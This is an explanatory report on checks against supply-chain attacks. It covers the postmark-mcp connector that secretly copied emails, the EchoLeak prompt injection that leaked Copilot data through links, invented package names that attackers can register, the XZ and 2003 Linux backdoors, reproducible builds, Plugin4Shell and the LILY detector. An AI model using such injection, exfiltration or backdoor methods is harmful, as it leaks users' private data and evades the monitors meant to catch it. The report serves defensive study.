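Postmark, an email delivery company, offers a connector that lets AI agents send email through its service. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools. On 15 September 2025, a developer published a copy of it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Postmark says it had no involvement and had never published its own connector there. The copy worked as expected until version 1.0.16, released two days later, which added one line that sent a blind copy of users' outgoing emails to an outside address.

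The security company Koi, which exposed the change, and Postmark both count 15 clean versions before it. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also dates the malicious behaviour to version 1.0.16. Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work and warns that such tools can be legitimate for months before they become malicious. But Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September. The clean run lasted about two days, so the number of versions was poor evidence of a safe record.

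Koi's automated scanner flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed, and the company's researchers then found the line. Koi sells this scanner and doesn't report how often it flags harmless updates. When Koi asked the developer for an explanation, the developer deleted the package without replying. Snyk found it gone from npm on 25 September, but copies already installed kept sending out their users' email.

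Nobody appears to have published a count of the stolen emails. Koi took a figure of 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and treated these as about 300 organisations sending 10 to 50 emails a day each. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, including the clean versions. One organisation can also download a package many times, so 300 may well be too high. Koi and The Hacker News say the connector copied every email, but the code Snyk published does not copy emails sent from a template.

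The same code shows why the user and the agent had little chance of noticing. After sending an email, the connector returned the intended recipient and the subject to the agent, but no sign that a copy had gone elsewhere. A transcript from version 1.0.16 would therefore look just like one from version 1.0.15, and a monitor that reads only transcripts could only guess, like Xu's monitors when the addresses were plausible. The agent's request would also have contained no evidence for Claude Code's classifier to detect, because the connector added the recipient afterwards.

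### Permitted recipients

A check on recipients has to examine the outgoing message itself, for example at the mail service. Snyk advises affected users to search their email logs for copies sent to the outside domain, but this works only after someone has identified that domain. A list of permitted recipients could have stopped the first copy, since the outside address would not have been on it.

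People often have good reasons to email someone new. If one email in 20 goes to a new contact (an invented figure), checking recipients against a list of existing contacts would hold up 50 of every 1,000 emails, nearly all of them harmless. Nobody appears to have published a measured false-alarm rate for this kind of check.

Comparing the outgoing message with the agent's request would cause fewer false alarms, because a new customer's address appears in both. It would also have caught the added recipient in postmark-mcp. But it fails if a prompt injection makes the agent add the recipient itself, because the address then appears in the request too. A list of existing contacts could still catch the added recipient in that case.

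In Outlook, Microsoft's email program, the AI assistant Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, accepts that this makes the product less convenient but says it can be very effective. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which is a reason to doubt approval as a safeguard. People may read an email sent in their own name more carefully than a shell command, but Microsoft gives no figures.

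A list of permitted recipients cannot catch a permitted address used for the wrong purpose. For example, an agent might email one customer's invoice to another customer when both addresses are on the list. Catching that mistake requires knowing whose invoice it is.

### A link that could carry data out of Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a user's work emails and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider influence those answers by sending the user an email with hidden instructions. The harmful part of the answer was an outside web address with private data written into it. The user's software requested that address automatically, without a click, and the request alone would have given the data away, because anyone who runs a website can see which addresses visitors request.

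Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June 2025. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to take data from an AI system in production. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, which had the same combination of access to private data, exposure to an outsider's text and a way to send data out.

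Microsoft already had a list of permitted domains when Aim Labs found the flaw. The list did not stop the leak, because a service on a permitted domain could forward the request to a domain that wasn't permitted. In June 2026, The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reported another flaw that could let data leave Copilot through a permitted domain. Microsoft also fixed that flaw, with no evidence of abuse.

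Reddy and Gujral describe two changes Microsoft made to Copilot. Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content, and the patches reportedly added options to keep it from using outside messages in some contexts. The second change has a drawback, since an email from outside the company may contain what the user is looking for.

Microsoft's account explains its general approach but doesn't mention EchoLeak. After a researcher reported an earlier flaw that let data out through images, Microsoft blocked that route outright, then did the same for certain untrusted links. It prefers such blocks to AI filters where possible because they don't depend on recognising the attack. A filter has to identify a malicious email however it is worded. Software that never loads outside images can't leak data through them, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

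### Checking the whole address

OpenAI uses a narrower check, and its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites wasn't enough. A trusted site may redirect a visitor elsewhere. Strict lists also produce frequent false alarms, because people visit far more sites than any list is likely to include, and frequent warnings can cause approval fatigue.

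OpenAI therefore checks whether the exact address is in an index of addresses that a separate program has already found on the public web. That program has no access to users' conversations or accounts. An address containing something private from a conversation is very unlikely to be in the index, even if its domain is well known. The agent can load an indexed address automatically. If the address isn't in the index, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

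This probably causes false alarms for legitimate private addresses, such as a link to a shared document. OpenAI says detections of conversation data about to be sent out are rare, but it publishes no rate of warnings or false alarms. Stating the consequence in the warning may help, as it did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

The check protects only against data leaving through the address. OpenAI points out that a page can pass and still contain false information or harmful instructions.

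### Packages that don't exist

The developer's document importer would probably use a package, which is ready-made software, to unpack archives. Python programmers usually get packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. A language model may recommend a package that isn't in the registry because the model made up a plausible name.

In a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

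An invented package name is dangerous because someone else can register it. Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm for free, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. In what researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent, and a developer who follows the model's suggestion installs the attacker's code.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test on five newer models in April 2026, using the same prompts and 199,840 samples.

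| Models | Share of named packages that did not exist |
|---|---|
| Open-source models in the original study, average | 21.7% |
| Commercial models in the original study, average | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best in the original study | 3.59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |

The one open-weight model in the newer group, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones. The commercial models show little sign of progress. Churilov also used a stricter test of whether a name was invented, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Under the older method, the five models' rates would have been between 4.6% and 6.1%, a range that includes the earlier commercial average.

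These rates come from models that answered a single prompt. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct the name, so fewer invented names should remain in its finished work. Churilov didn't test agents, or models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.

Attackers seem to have claimed few of the names so far. Of the 2,282 invented names in the 2026 samples, someone had registered 25 (about 1%) by early November. One of these packages had contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them. More worryingly, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

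For six months, Churilov had accidentally left online a list of names that all five models invented. This allowed a comparison with names that had stayed private. Someone registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 private ones, about 1% of each group. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect of publication, but strangers clearly didn't rush to register the published names.

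### What a list of known packages catches

Looking up each name in the package registry before installing it reliably catches invented names that nobody has registered. These names do no immediate harm, because the installation fails. Once an attacker registers an invented name, the lookup succeeds and the check passes it. Checking early is still useful, because it keeps unregistered names out of code, where they could become dangerous if an attacker registered them later.

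An older copy of the store's list, by contrast, protects a company from new malicious packages but also raises false alarms about new legitimate ones. The lists in Churilov's first version dated from 2025, so they flagged all 25 names that people registered after the models had invented them. But they also flagged 161 names of packages that already existed when the models suggested them, mostly because the lists were out of date.

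False alarms also occur because a Python package can have one name in the store and another in code. Programmers install Pillow, for example, but their code imports it as PIL. Claude Haiku 4.5 named about 30,000 packages in Churilov's test, and the original check flagged 1,394 of these mentions. Of those, 189 were correct import names and 51 were packages that already existed. The check wrongly flagged only about 0.8% of the legitimate mentions, but these false alarms made up 17% of its flags.

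An incomplete list of known package names can produce many false flags. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. When the list omitted the modules that come with Python, the apparent rate rose to 32.3%, so nearly a quarter of the flags would have been false. Churilov found no such modules among the flagged names, which suggests that this mistake is easy to avoid.

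*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a tool meant to catch names that somebody had already registered. The tool first looks up a package on PyPI. If the package exists, a classifier judges whether it looks suspicious, mainly from the number of maintainers and whether it links to a GitHub page. In tests with two small models, the tool flagged 179 of 823 package mentions. Half of the flagged names did not exist, and the classifier judged the other half suspicious.

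Raj and Sahu conclude that a simple lookup would have caught only half of the problem, which probably overstates how much the classifier adds. Of its 90 flags, 36 were for "pil" and 18 were for five other names, such as "faiss" and "skimage". Correct code uses all six names to import well-known packages, though installing a package under one of them would be a mistake. The tool extracts names from both install commands and import statements, and Raj and Sahu don't separate the two, so many of these 54 flags could be false alarms.

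How often a flagged package remained depended on what users asked for. After one retry, the smaller model's output still contained one in 0% of data engineering tasks and 5% of security and operations tasks, but in 73% of one group of prompts written to provoke invented package names. When the larger model was also allowed to try, 72 of the 300 prompts still ended with a warning. Ordinary users should see far fewer warnings, because 105 of the 300 prompts were adversarial.

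None of these lookups would have stopped postmark-mcp, because it was a real package on npm. A company could have avoided it by allowing only packages that the software's maker lists as official. Microsoft (2025) had recommended in April that organisations allow only approved packages, and warned that a tool can change after a user approves it. A list of approved names alone wouldn't catch such a change, because version 1.0.16 had the same name as the clean versions before it.

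A list can also record the approved version, so that an update has to wait for a new approval. Somebody then has to review every release, and postmark-mcp had about 15 in its first two days. Legitimate security fixes would have to wait too. But the review of version 1.0.16 could have been short, because the only notable change from the previous version was the line with the extra recipient.

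## The XZ Utils backdoor and comparing releases with their source

Comparing the release with its public source code could have exposed postmark-mcp, but the same check would have been harder to interpret for XZ Utils, the compression software that a trusted co-maintainer backdoored in February 2024. XZ Utils release packages normally contained files that were missing from the public code, so one extra file was not suspicious.

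### A delay of half a second

In early 2024, the developer Andres Freund noticed that SSH logins to his test installations of Debian had become slow and were using an unusual amount of processor time. Debian is a widely used Linux operating system assembled from thousands of open-source programs, and SSH is the standard way to control a server remotely. A memory-checking tool was also reporting errors in liblzma, the compression library in XZ Utils.

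In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that the time taken to refuse a login rose from about 0.3 seconds to 0.8 seconds after the backdoored library was installed. He traced the malicious code to the XZ project itself, having first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy. The backdoor let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

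The account responsible, "Jia Tan", had been a helpful contributor for more than two years. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the account's first patch, which was harmless, to October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, then complained that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow, and pressed him to share control of what he called an unpaid hobby project. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. The Intercept (2024) notes that a co-maintainer's changes did not need approval, so there was no pull request that someone could have rejected.

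Jia Tan published the first backdoored version, 5.6.0, on 24 February 2024. Freund privately warned Debian and other distributions 33 days later, on 28 March. By then the backdoor had reached Debian's development branches and a test version of the Fedora distribution, but few finished releases.

Other people had seen one of the symptoms earlier, when the memory errors appeared on Red Hat's distributions from 4 March. Jia Tan responded with a supposed fix, which the timeline calls an effective misdirection. The maintainer's plausible explanation probably made the errors seem less urgent. In BinaryAudit, Opus 4.6 likewise stopped investigating a suspicious command once it had an innocent explanation for it.

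Freund's discovery was lucky because it depended on a side effect that the backdoor could have worked without. He also had to be curious enough to investigate a half-second delay. His timings were a simple before-and-after comparison of a program's behavior, but he made them because something already seemed wrong.

### Files that were only in the release package

Like many open-source projects, XZ published its code in two forms. The public repository held the code and its history, and the maintainer prepared a release package for people who wanted to build the program. Debian built its copy from the release package.

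Freund found that one part of the backdoor was only in the release packages. Most of it was in the repository, among test data files that few people would review carefully. Someone who read only the repository would therefore have missed the part that activated the rest.

Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed the extra file. But preparing a package normally adds many legitimate files, so according to the timeline, this one wasn't suspicious by itself. In a made-up example, suppose the process adds 50 legitimate files and one harmful one. A comparison that flags every added file catches the harmful one, but only about 2% of the flagged files are harmful.

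The harmful file was an altered version of a standard file that other projects also use. That standard file would have been a better reference, because reviewers comparing the two would have had to explain only the alterations.

After the discovery, Arch Linux switched from the release packages to building XZ from the repository on 28 March, and Haiku did the same two days later. People who read the repository can then see everything that goes into the program. An attacker with Jia Tan's access could still put the whole backdoor in the repository, but would have to leave it in the public history, where a careful reader might find it.

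### Two lines in a copy of the Linux kernel

In 2003, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, kept their main code in a version-control system called BitKeeper. CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* recounts that some developers disliked BitKeeper, so its maker also provided a copy of the code in an older system called CVS. That November, someone apparently broke into the CVS server and added two lines of code to the copy.

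The copy was supposed to match the original exactly. McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, describes how his company, BitMover, updated and checked it every night. Software converted the BitKeeper code on an internal machine and copied the updated files to the public server. It then calculated a checksum, a short fingerprint of the contents, on both machines and emailed the staff if the two differed.

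When one file didn't match, McVoy found that its latest changes lacked the usual pointer to an approved change in BitKeeper. He replaced the file and, not yet realising what the two lines did, told the kernel developers' mailing list that it was no big deal.

A developer asked to see them, and McVoy posted them. Ten minutes later, another developer replied that they looked odd, and 15 minutes after that, a third suggested that they were an attempted backdoor, which would have given full control of a machine to any program that called a common function with an unusual combination of options. McVoy agreed and admitted that he had missed it.

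The comparison therefore worked even though McVoy, who received the alert, didn't recognise the danger. He only had to see that the lines didn't belong. The other developers then had just two lines to examine, and they knew that someone had added them without permission. The developer with the 3,000-line importer has neither a short list of lines to check nor a warning that any of them are suspect.

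A mismatch doesn't show whether an attack or a fault caused it. McVoy spent part of the day testing whether his own conversion software had caused this one, but still corrected the file within 24 hours.

The developers disagreed about how close the lines came to doing harm. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, said they could not have reached an official release, because he accepted changes only by email or through BitKeeper. McVoy thought someone using the CVS copy might have accidentally included them in a patch they sent in. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, pointed out that a distribution could have built its kernel from that copy.

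Torvalds added that tampering with the public BitKeeper copies would also have been noticed. He worked on a private copy, and his next update to a public copy would fail if that copy contained a change his didn't have.

Ts'o also warned of an attack that none of these comparisons would catch. Someone could write a patch that claimed to fix a bug but opened a security hole, mix it in with plausible changes, and make it appear to come from a trusted developer. The agent's pull request in July 2026 was a version of this attack, though it came from a stranger.

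| | Linux kernel, 2003 | XZ Utils, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker could change | Only the secondary copy | The repository and the release packages |
| Whether the two versions should have matched | Yes, exactly | No, because packaging adds files |
| What led to the discovery | An automatic comparison | Slow logins and memory errors |
| Time from the change to a warning | Less than a day | About five weeks |

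The kernel developers had a reference that the attacker couldn't change, and every difference from it meant something had gone wrong. XZ's repository was a much weaker reference because Jia Tan controlled both it and the packages, and most differences between the two were harmless.

### Reproducible builds

Even if a release package matches its repository exactly, users can still receive a malicious payload, because most of them install a program that somebody else compiled. An attacker who controls the computer that compiles the program can add a payload that appears nowhere in the source.

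*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes one such attack, which became public in 2019 and targeted at least three games companies. The attackers changed one line in the companies' programming tools, which then built outside code into the finished games.

Reproducible builds make it possible to check for this. heise online's *Debian 14* defines a reproducible package as one that comes out identical, bit for bit, whenever someone compiles the same source in the same build environment. The check works like this:

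1. The distributor publishes the source and the details of the build environment, such as the version of the compiler.
2. The distributor compiles the source and publishes the resulting program.
3. Other people compile the same source in the same environment on their own machines.
4. They compare their results with the published program, bit for bit.

According to Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that develops these methods, the aim is for several outside parties to agree on whether anyone has compromised a build. If an attacker altered the program on the distributor's machine, everyone else's build will differ from the published one.

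Most of the work goes into removing harmless differences between builds. For example, if a compiler writes the current time into each program, two untampered builds of the same source won't match, so developers have to leave out the time or fix it at an agreed value. Once they have removed all such differences, any remaining mismatch deserves investigation, as in the kernel case.

Adding builders helps more than adding readers if the builders are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising any one builder. With three builders, the chance of compromising all of them is about 1 in 8,000. But if all three get their compiler from the same source, the attacker may need to compromise only that source.

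### How widely distributions use them

Debian's reproducibility requirement took effect on 9 May 2026 and applies to the development of Debian 14, according to It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that its software would keep new packages that could not be reproduced out of "testing", the branch that becomes the next release. The software also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible.

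The requirement has gaps. As worded, it doesn't remove packages that were already in testing and had never been reproducible. In a follow-up message, the release team said it would allow exceptions and hoped their number would fall. One important exception is the Linux kernel's source package, for which Debian's list of overrides has waived the check since 27 June 2026. Failing the check would therefore not keep a new kernel version out of testing, though the waiver isn't a sign that anything is wrong with the kernel.

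Someone other than the distributor also has to rebuild a reproducible package for it to protect anyone. In February 2026, Reproducible Builds described Debian's public service for this, reproduce.debian.net, which runs software that monitors a distribution's official packages and tries to reproduce them. In April, Reproducible Builds also reported a decentralised monitoring system for the NixOS distribution and new verification tools in the build service of openSUSE, another distribution.

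Phone apps are harder to check because they reach users through an app store. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal. Wheeler writes that Telegram is hard to check on iPhones because Apple encrypts even free apps, so a user can't normally extract the program to compare it.

### Testing a compiler with another compiler

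If every builder uses the same corrupted compiler, their results will match even though all of them are corrupted. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source may not help, because people normally compile a new version of a compiler with an old one, and a corrupted compiler can add its payload to each new copy of itself.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this attack famous in his lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", and he had tried it on real colleagues. His corrupted compiler had a bug that made it grow by one byte each time they recompiled it. They noticed the growth and experimented until the attack stopped working, though Thompson wasn't sure they ever understood what it was. Like the slow logins in 2024, the extra byte was a mistake a more careful attacker could have avoided.

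Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that doesn't depend on such mistakes, from an idea by Henry Spencer. Let *A* be the compiler under test, *s* its published source and *T* a second compiler from somewhere else. Write *c*(*s*, *X*) for the program that results when compiler *X* compiles *s*. In the simplest case, where an earlier copy of *A* compiled *A*, the test has two stages:

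$$X_1 = c(s, T) \qquad\qquad X_2 = c(s, X_1)$$

The tester then checks whether *X*₂ is identical to *A*, bit for bit.

The first result, *X*₁, will normally differ from *A*, because two compilers rarely translate the same source into the same instructions. But if *A* has no hidden payload, *X*₁ and *A* should behave the same way, since both are translations of *s*. When *X*₁ compiles *s*, the result, *X*₂, should therefore match what *A* would produce from *s*, which is a copy of *A*. If *A* contains a payload that isn't in the source, *X*₂ won't contain it and will differ from *A*.

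If *A* compiles its own source and the result is the same, that shows that the compiler gives consistent results, which the test requires. But a corrupted compiler that copies its payload exactly will also pass this check, so the test needs the second compiler as an independent reference.

The second compiler can be slow and imperfect, as long as it can compile the source and has no hidden code that would affect this test. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler supported the method with a formal proof and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and in everyday use, and a small compiler with a deliberate payload.

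Adoption has been slow. Wheeler describes only one real-world use, on GNU Mes, a small compiler that helps build the operating system GNU Guix from source. Developers rebuilt it on three distributions with three major versions of GCC, and all the results were identical. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three systems shared many components and the compilers were all versions of GCC. The developers later added a different compiler and got the same result.

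### Harmless source and matching source

A match shows that the program came from the source, but the source itself may be harmful. Wheeler says that a compiler that passes his test can still be malicious, but that people can then check it by reading its source instead of its machine instructions. In 2016, for example, users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding code to their programs that reported on their use. Wheeler's test could not normally detect such behaviour.

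Reproducible builds alone would probably not have exposed the XZ backdoor either. Rebuilders who started from the same release package would have compiled the same harmful code and could have gotten identical results. One of Jia Tan's earliest patches fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. The timeline treats that patch as innocent, and making the build reproducible would not have hindered planting a backdoor in its source.

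Anyone who rebuilt XZ Utils from the repository would have left out the part of the backdoor that was only in the release package. Their build should then have differed from the distributed one, and someone investigating the difference might have found the backdoor. The choice of source to rebuild from can therefore matter as much as the precision of the comparison.

These methods do little to help the importer catch the harmful line. The agent put it in the source, so every honest builder will compile it into the same program. The methods can still show that nobody added anything else later. Suppose the company's reviewers would catch half of all backdoors in source code (an invented figure). Perfect build checks would stop attackers from bypassing those reviewers, but the reviewers would still miss the other half.

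### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

Coding agents also install software for their own use, including plugins. To prevent a repeat of the postmark-mcp incident, a plugin marketplace can pin each plugin to a version that somebody has reviewed. The marketplace records a 40-character fingerprint of that version, and the agent is supposed to install only that version.

On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that four major coding agents didn't properly enforce pinned plugin versions. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the approved version but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while the pin still appeared to work.

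The agents had an excellent reference in the pinned version, but they didn't compare it with what they received. BitMover's process in 2003 did compare the files after copying them. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes a one-line fix that checks the version received and stops if it doesn't match the pin. AIR argues that marketplaces can't fully solve the problem themselves, because the check has to happen inside the agent.

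*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced a harmless plugin that was already installed. Choosing plugins carefully would therefore not have protected users, and neither would permission prompts if the update never triggered one.

AIR says that millions of agents were vulnerable, not that they were attacked. The company sells a product that it says protected its customers, so it has an interest in making the flaw sound serious. But Anthropic and OpenAI changed their software after AIR reported the problem to vendors in June, which supports the basic finding. When AIR published its report, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had decided to retire Gemini CLI without fixing it.

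## Comparing how a program behaves before and after a change

A tool can run the versions of a program from before and after a change and compare what they do, as well as comparing their text. This can help show whether a developer's latest change is harmful, which pinned versions and reproducible builds don't show. It is most useful when the diff is too long for anyone to read.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes LILY, a tool that makes this comparison automatically. The tests included releases of the programming language PHP that differed by more than two million lines on average. When LILY found a backdoor in one of them, its report pointed to about 11 lines.

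### Fuzzing and system calls

LILY needs inputs that make the program do something, and it gets them by fuzzing, which means running the program on many random or deliberately malformed inputs. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) calls fuzzing one of the most effective ways to find bugs and vulnerabilities, but adds that each run takes many hours of preparation. For example, someone has to write a harness, the code that passes the generated inputs to the program. The harness for an image library loads each input as if it were an image.

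LILY uses the fuzzer AFL++, which starts with a few sample inputs, alters them at random and records which parts of the program each one runs. When an altered input reaches new code, AFL++ keeps it and alters it further, so its inputs gradually get deeper into the program. Some large projects already fuzz new changes for about ten minutes as part of their automatic checks.

Those checks mostly look for crashes. A backdoor normally doesn't cause one, as Marcozzi, Kokkonis and Zacchiroli point out in *Finding backdoors with fuzzing*, so an ordinary fuzzer could find the secret trigger and report nothing.

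LILY therefore monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. A backdoor that does any of these things has to make system calls too. For each input, LILY records which types of call the program made, but not details such as which file it opened.

### How LILY decides what to flag

LILY checks a new version in four steps:

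1. It takes the inputs that the fuzzer kept while testing earlier versions and runs them on the new version. The sets of system calls they produce count as normal behaviour.
2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. If an input produces one of the normal sets of calls, LILY treats that input as safe.
3. If the set of calls is unusual, LILY runs the same input on the old version. If the old version makes the same calls, the change didn't cause the behaviour, and LILY again treats the input as safe.
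4. It flags whatever is left.

LILY therefore flags only behaviour that is both unusual for the new version and absent from the old one. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli's talk *Bringing Automatic Detection of Backdoors to the CI Pipeline* (2026) illustrates the third step with PHP's built-in web server. The fuzzer sends a request with an enormous declared size. The new version refuses it, using different system calls from those it uses to answer a normal request. But the old version refuses it in the same way, so LILY discards the finding.

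LILY uses the new version to define normal behaviour, even though that version is under suspicion. If an update makes a program record every request in a log file, for example, almost every input will produce system calls that the old version never made. Running the earlier inputs on the new version makes the logging part of the baseline, so LILY doesn't flag it.

### From a long diff to a few lines

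In 2011, attackers replaced the official release of vsFTPd, a file-transfer server, with a backdoored copy. Anyone who logged in with a username containing a smiley face could get full control of the server. When Kokkonis and colleagues fuzzed the infected release, AFL++ eventually generated such a username. The server responded by opening a network connection and starting a command shell, a combination of calls that none of the earlier inputs had produced. The previous release did not do this when given the same username, so LILY flagged the behavior.

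LILY then traced the behaviour back to the code by recording which changed lines had run and using a debugger to find the lines that led to the unusual calls. It reported the lines that both methods found, along with the input that triggered the behaviour. This narrowed the diff between the two releases from 1,407 lines in five files to seven lines in one file.

Kokkonis and colleagues also planted backdoors in newer releases of 13 programs and measured the reports. These are averages over several pairs of releases:

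| Program | Lines in the diff | Lines in the report |
|---|---|---|
| PHP (web server) | 2,144,179 | 11 |
| OpenSSL | 625,018 | 2 |
| Sudo | 323,448 | 12 |
| libtiff | 99,353 | 1 |
| vsFTPd | 1,589 | 6 |

Every report pointed to code that revealed the backdoor. A maintainer who receives such a report has little code to examine, much like the kernel developers in 2003, who had only two suspicious lines. The maintainer also has an input that sets off the backdoor, so they can trigger it in isolation and watch what it does.

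However, the researchers judged the reports themselves, and they already knew each release contained a backdoor. They didn't test whether a busy maintainer would reach the right verdict. The short reports also come only from runs in which LILY found something. If it misses a backdoor, the maintainer gets no report and may take that as a reason not to read the two million lines.

### Detection and false alarms

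The main evaluation used commits (single recorded changes to a project's code) and whole releases, which usually contain many commits. The researchers ran LILY 20 times on every pair of versions, for ten minutes each time.

| | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored versions tested | 13 | 50 |
| Runs that found the backdoor | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
| Safe versions tested | 432 | 50 |
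| Runs with a false alarm | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

LILY found every backdoor in at least one of its 20 runs, but a project would normally run it once per change, so the percentage of runs that find the backdoor matters more. That percentage varies between programs and was only 39% for releases of the image library libpng. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute the low scores to old releases with immature harnesses, and LILY did better on the same backdoors when it tested them as commits.

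Three of the 13 backdoors came from real attacks on PHP and the file-transfer servers vsFTPd and ProFTPD. The paper concludes that LILY could have prevented all three incidents. This is convincing for vsFTPd, where all 20 runs on the backdoored version found the backdoor. Only 16 of 20 runs did so for PHP and 14 of 20 for ProFTPD, so a single run would have had a fair chance of missing either. At ProFTPD's 70% success rate, at least one of three independent runs would find the backdoor about 97% of the time.

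The other ten backdoors were synthetic. Nine of the 13 let an attacker run commands or code, which is a drastic thing for an image library or a PDF reader to do and should be fairly easy to notice in its system calls. But LILY also found the backdoors that used only types of call the program already made.

Most of the false alarms came from a few changes. Two updates to the sound library libsndfile each set off an alarm in all 20 runs, accounting for 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases. Without them, the false alarm rate on releases would have been about 0.3%. Running LILY again wouldn't help with updates like these, because the alarm recurs every time. Among the commits, 12 of the 17 false alarms came from four PHP merges that each combined many changes.

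The PHP project made 70,810 commits in roughly 15 years. At the average rate of 0.2%, one run per commit would have caused about 140 false alarms, or nine a year, which seems bearable. At LILY's rate on PHP's web server, 12 in 720 runs, there would have been about 80 a year. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately chose commits of all sizes, and huge merges are likely to be rarer in practice than in their sample.

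Even so, most alarms could be false. If one in 1,000 commits had a backdoor, about a third of LILY's alarms on commits would be real. At the same rate for releases, about one in 50 alarms would be real. Backdoors are presumably much rarer than that in both commits and releases. False alarms from LILY are less of a burden than a human reviewer's vague suspicions would be, because each alarm comes with a few lines of code and an input to try.

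Kokkonis and colleagues also compare LILY with a machine-learning tool that looks for unusual activity by a project's contributors. That tool detected 15 of 19 attacks, with an average false-alarm rate of 10.75%. The comparison is loose because they couldn't get the tool to run and most of the 19 attacks were of kinds LILY doesn't cover. The comparison also lists no false alarms for LILY on PHP, but the paper's own results include 12.

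### Why both conditions matter

The researchers repeated the false-alarm test with each of LILY's two conditions switched off in turn:

| What LILY flagged | False alarms, commits | False alarms, releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anything unusual for the new version | 14% | 20% |
| Anything the old version didn't do | 10% | 58% |
| Only behaviour that was both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Neither condition would be usable alone. Programs often do unusual things for good reasons, such as refusing an enormous request. They also often do new things, since updates are meant to add them. Several years of legitimate changes can separate two releases in a Linux distribution.

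Ordinary code changes often alter a program's behaviour, so a reviewer who treated every difference as suspicious would object to most ordinary work. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) used a language model to write tests that give different results before and after a change. It succeeded for 78.2% of 463 pull requests from popular Python projects, even though each pull request changed at most three source files.

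Requiring both conditions produces fewer false alarms than their separate rates would suggest. If the two kinds of false alarm had been independent, about 1.4% of the runs on commits would have had both. The actual rate is about a seventh of that, at least partly because the same input has to meet both conditions.

Requiring both conditions could also make LILY miss backdoors that one condition alone would have caught. The paper gives no detection rates for the reduced versions. But the full version caught the backdoor in 90% of the runs on commits, so dropping a condition could have raised that rate by at most ten percentage points.

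### What LILY can't find

If a backdoor is already in the program when a project starts using LILY, the comparison doesn't reveal it, because the old version has it too.

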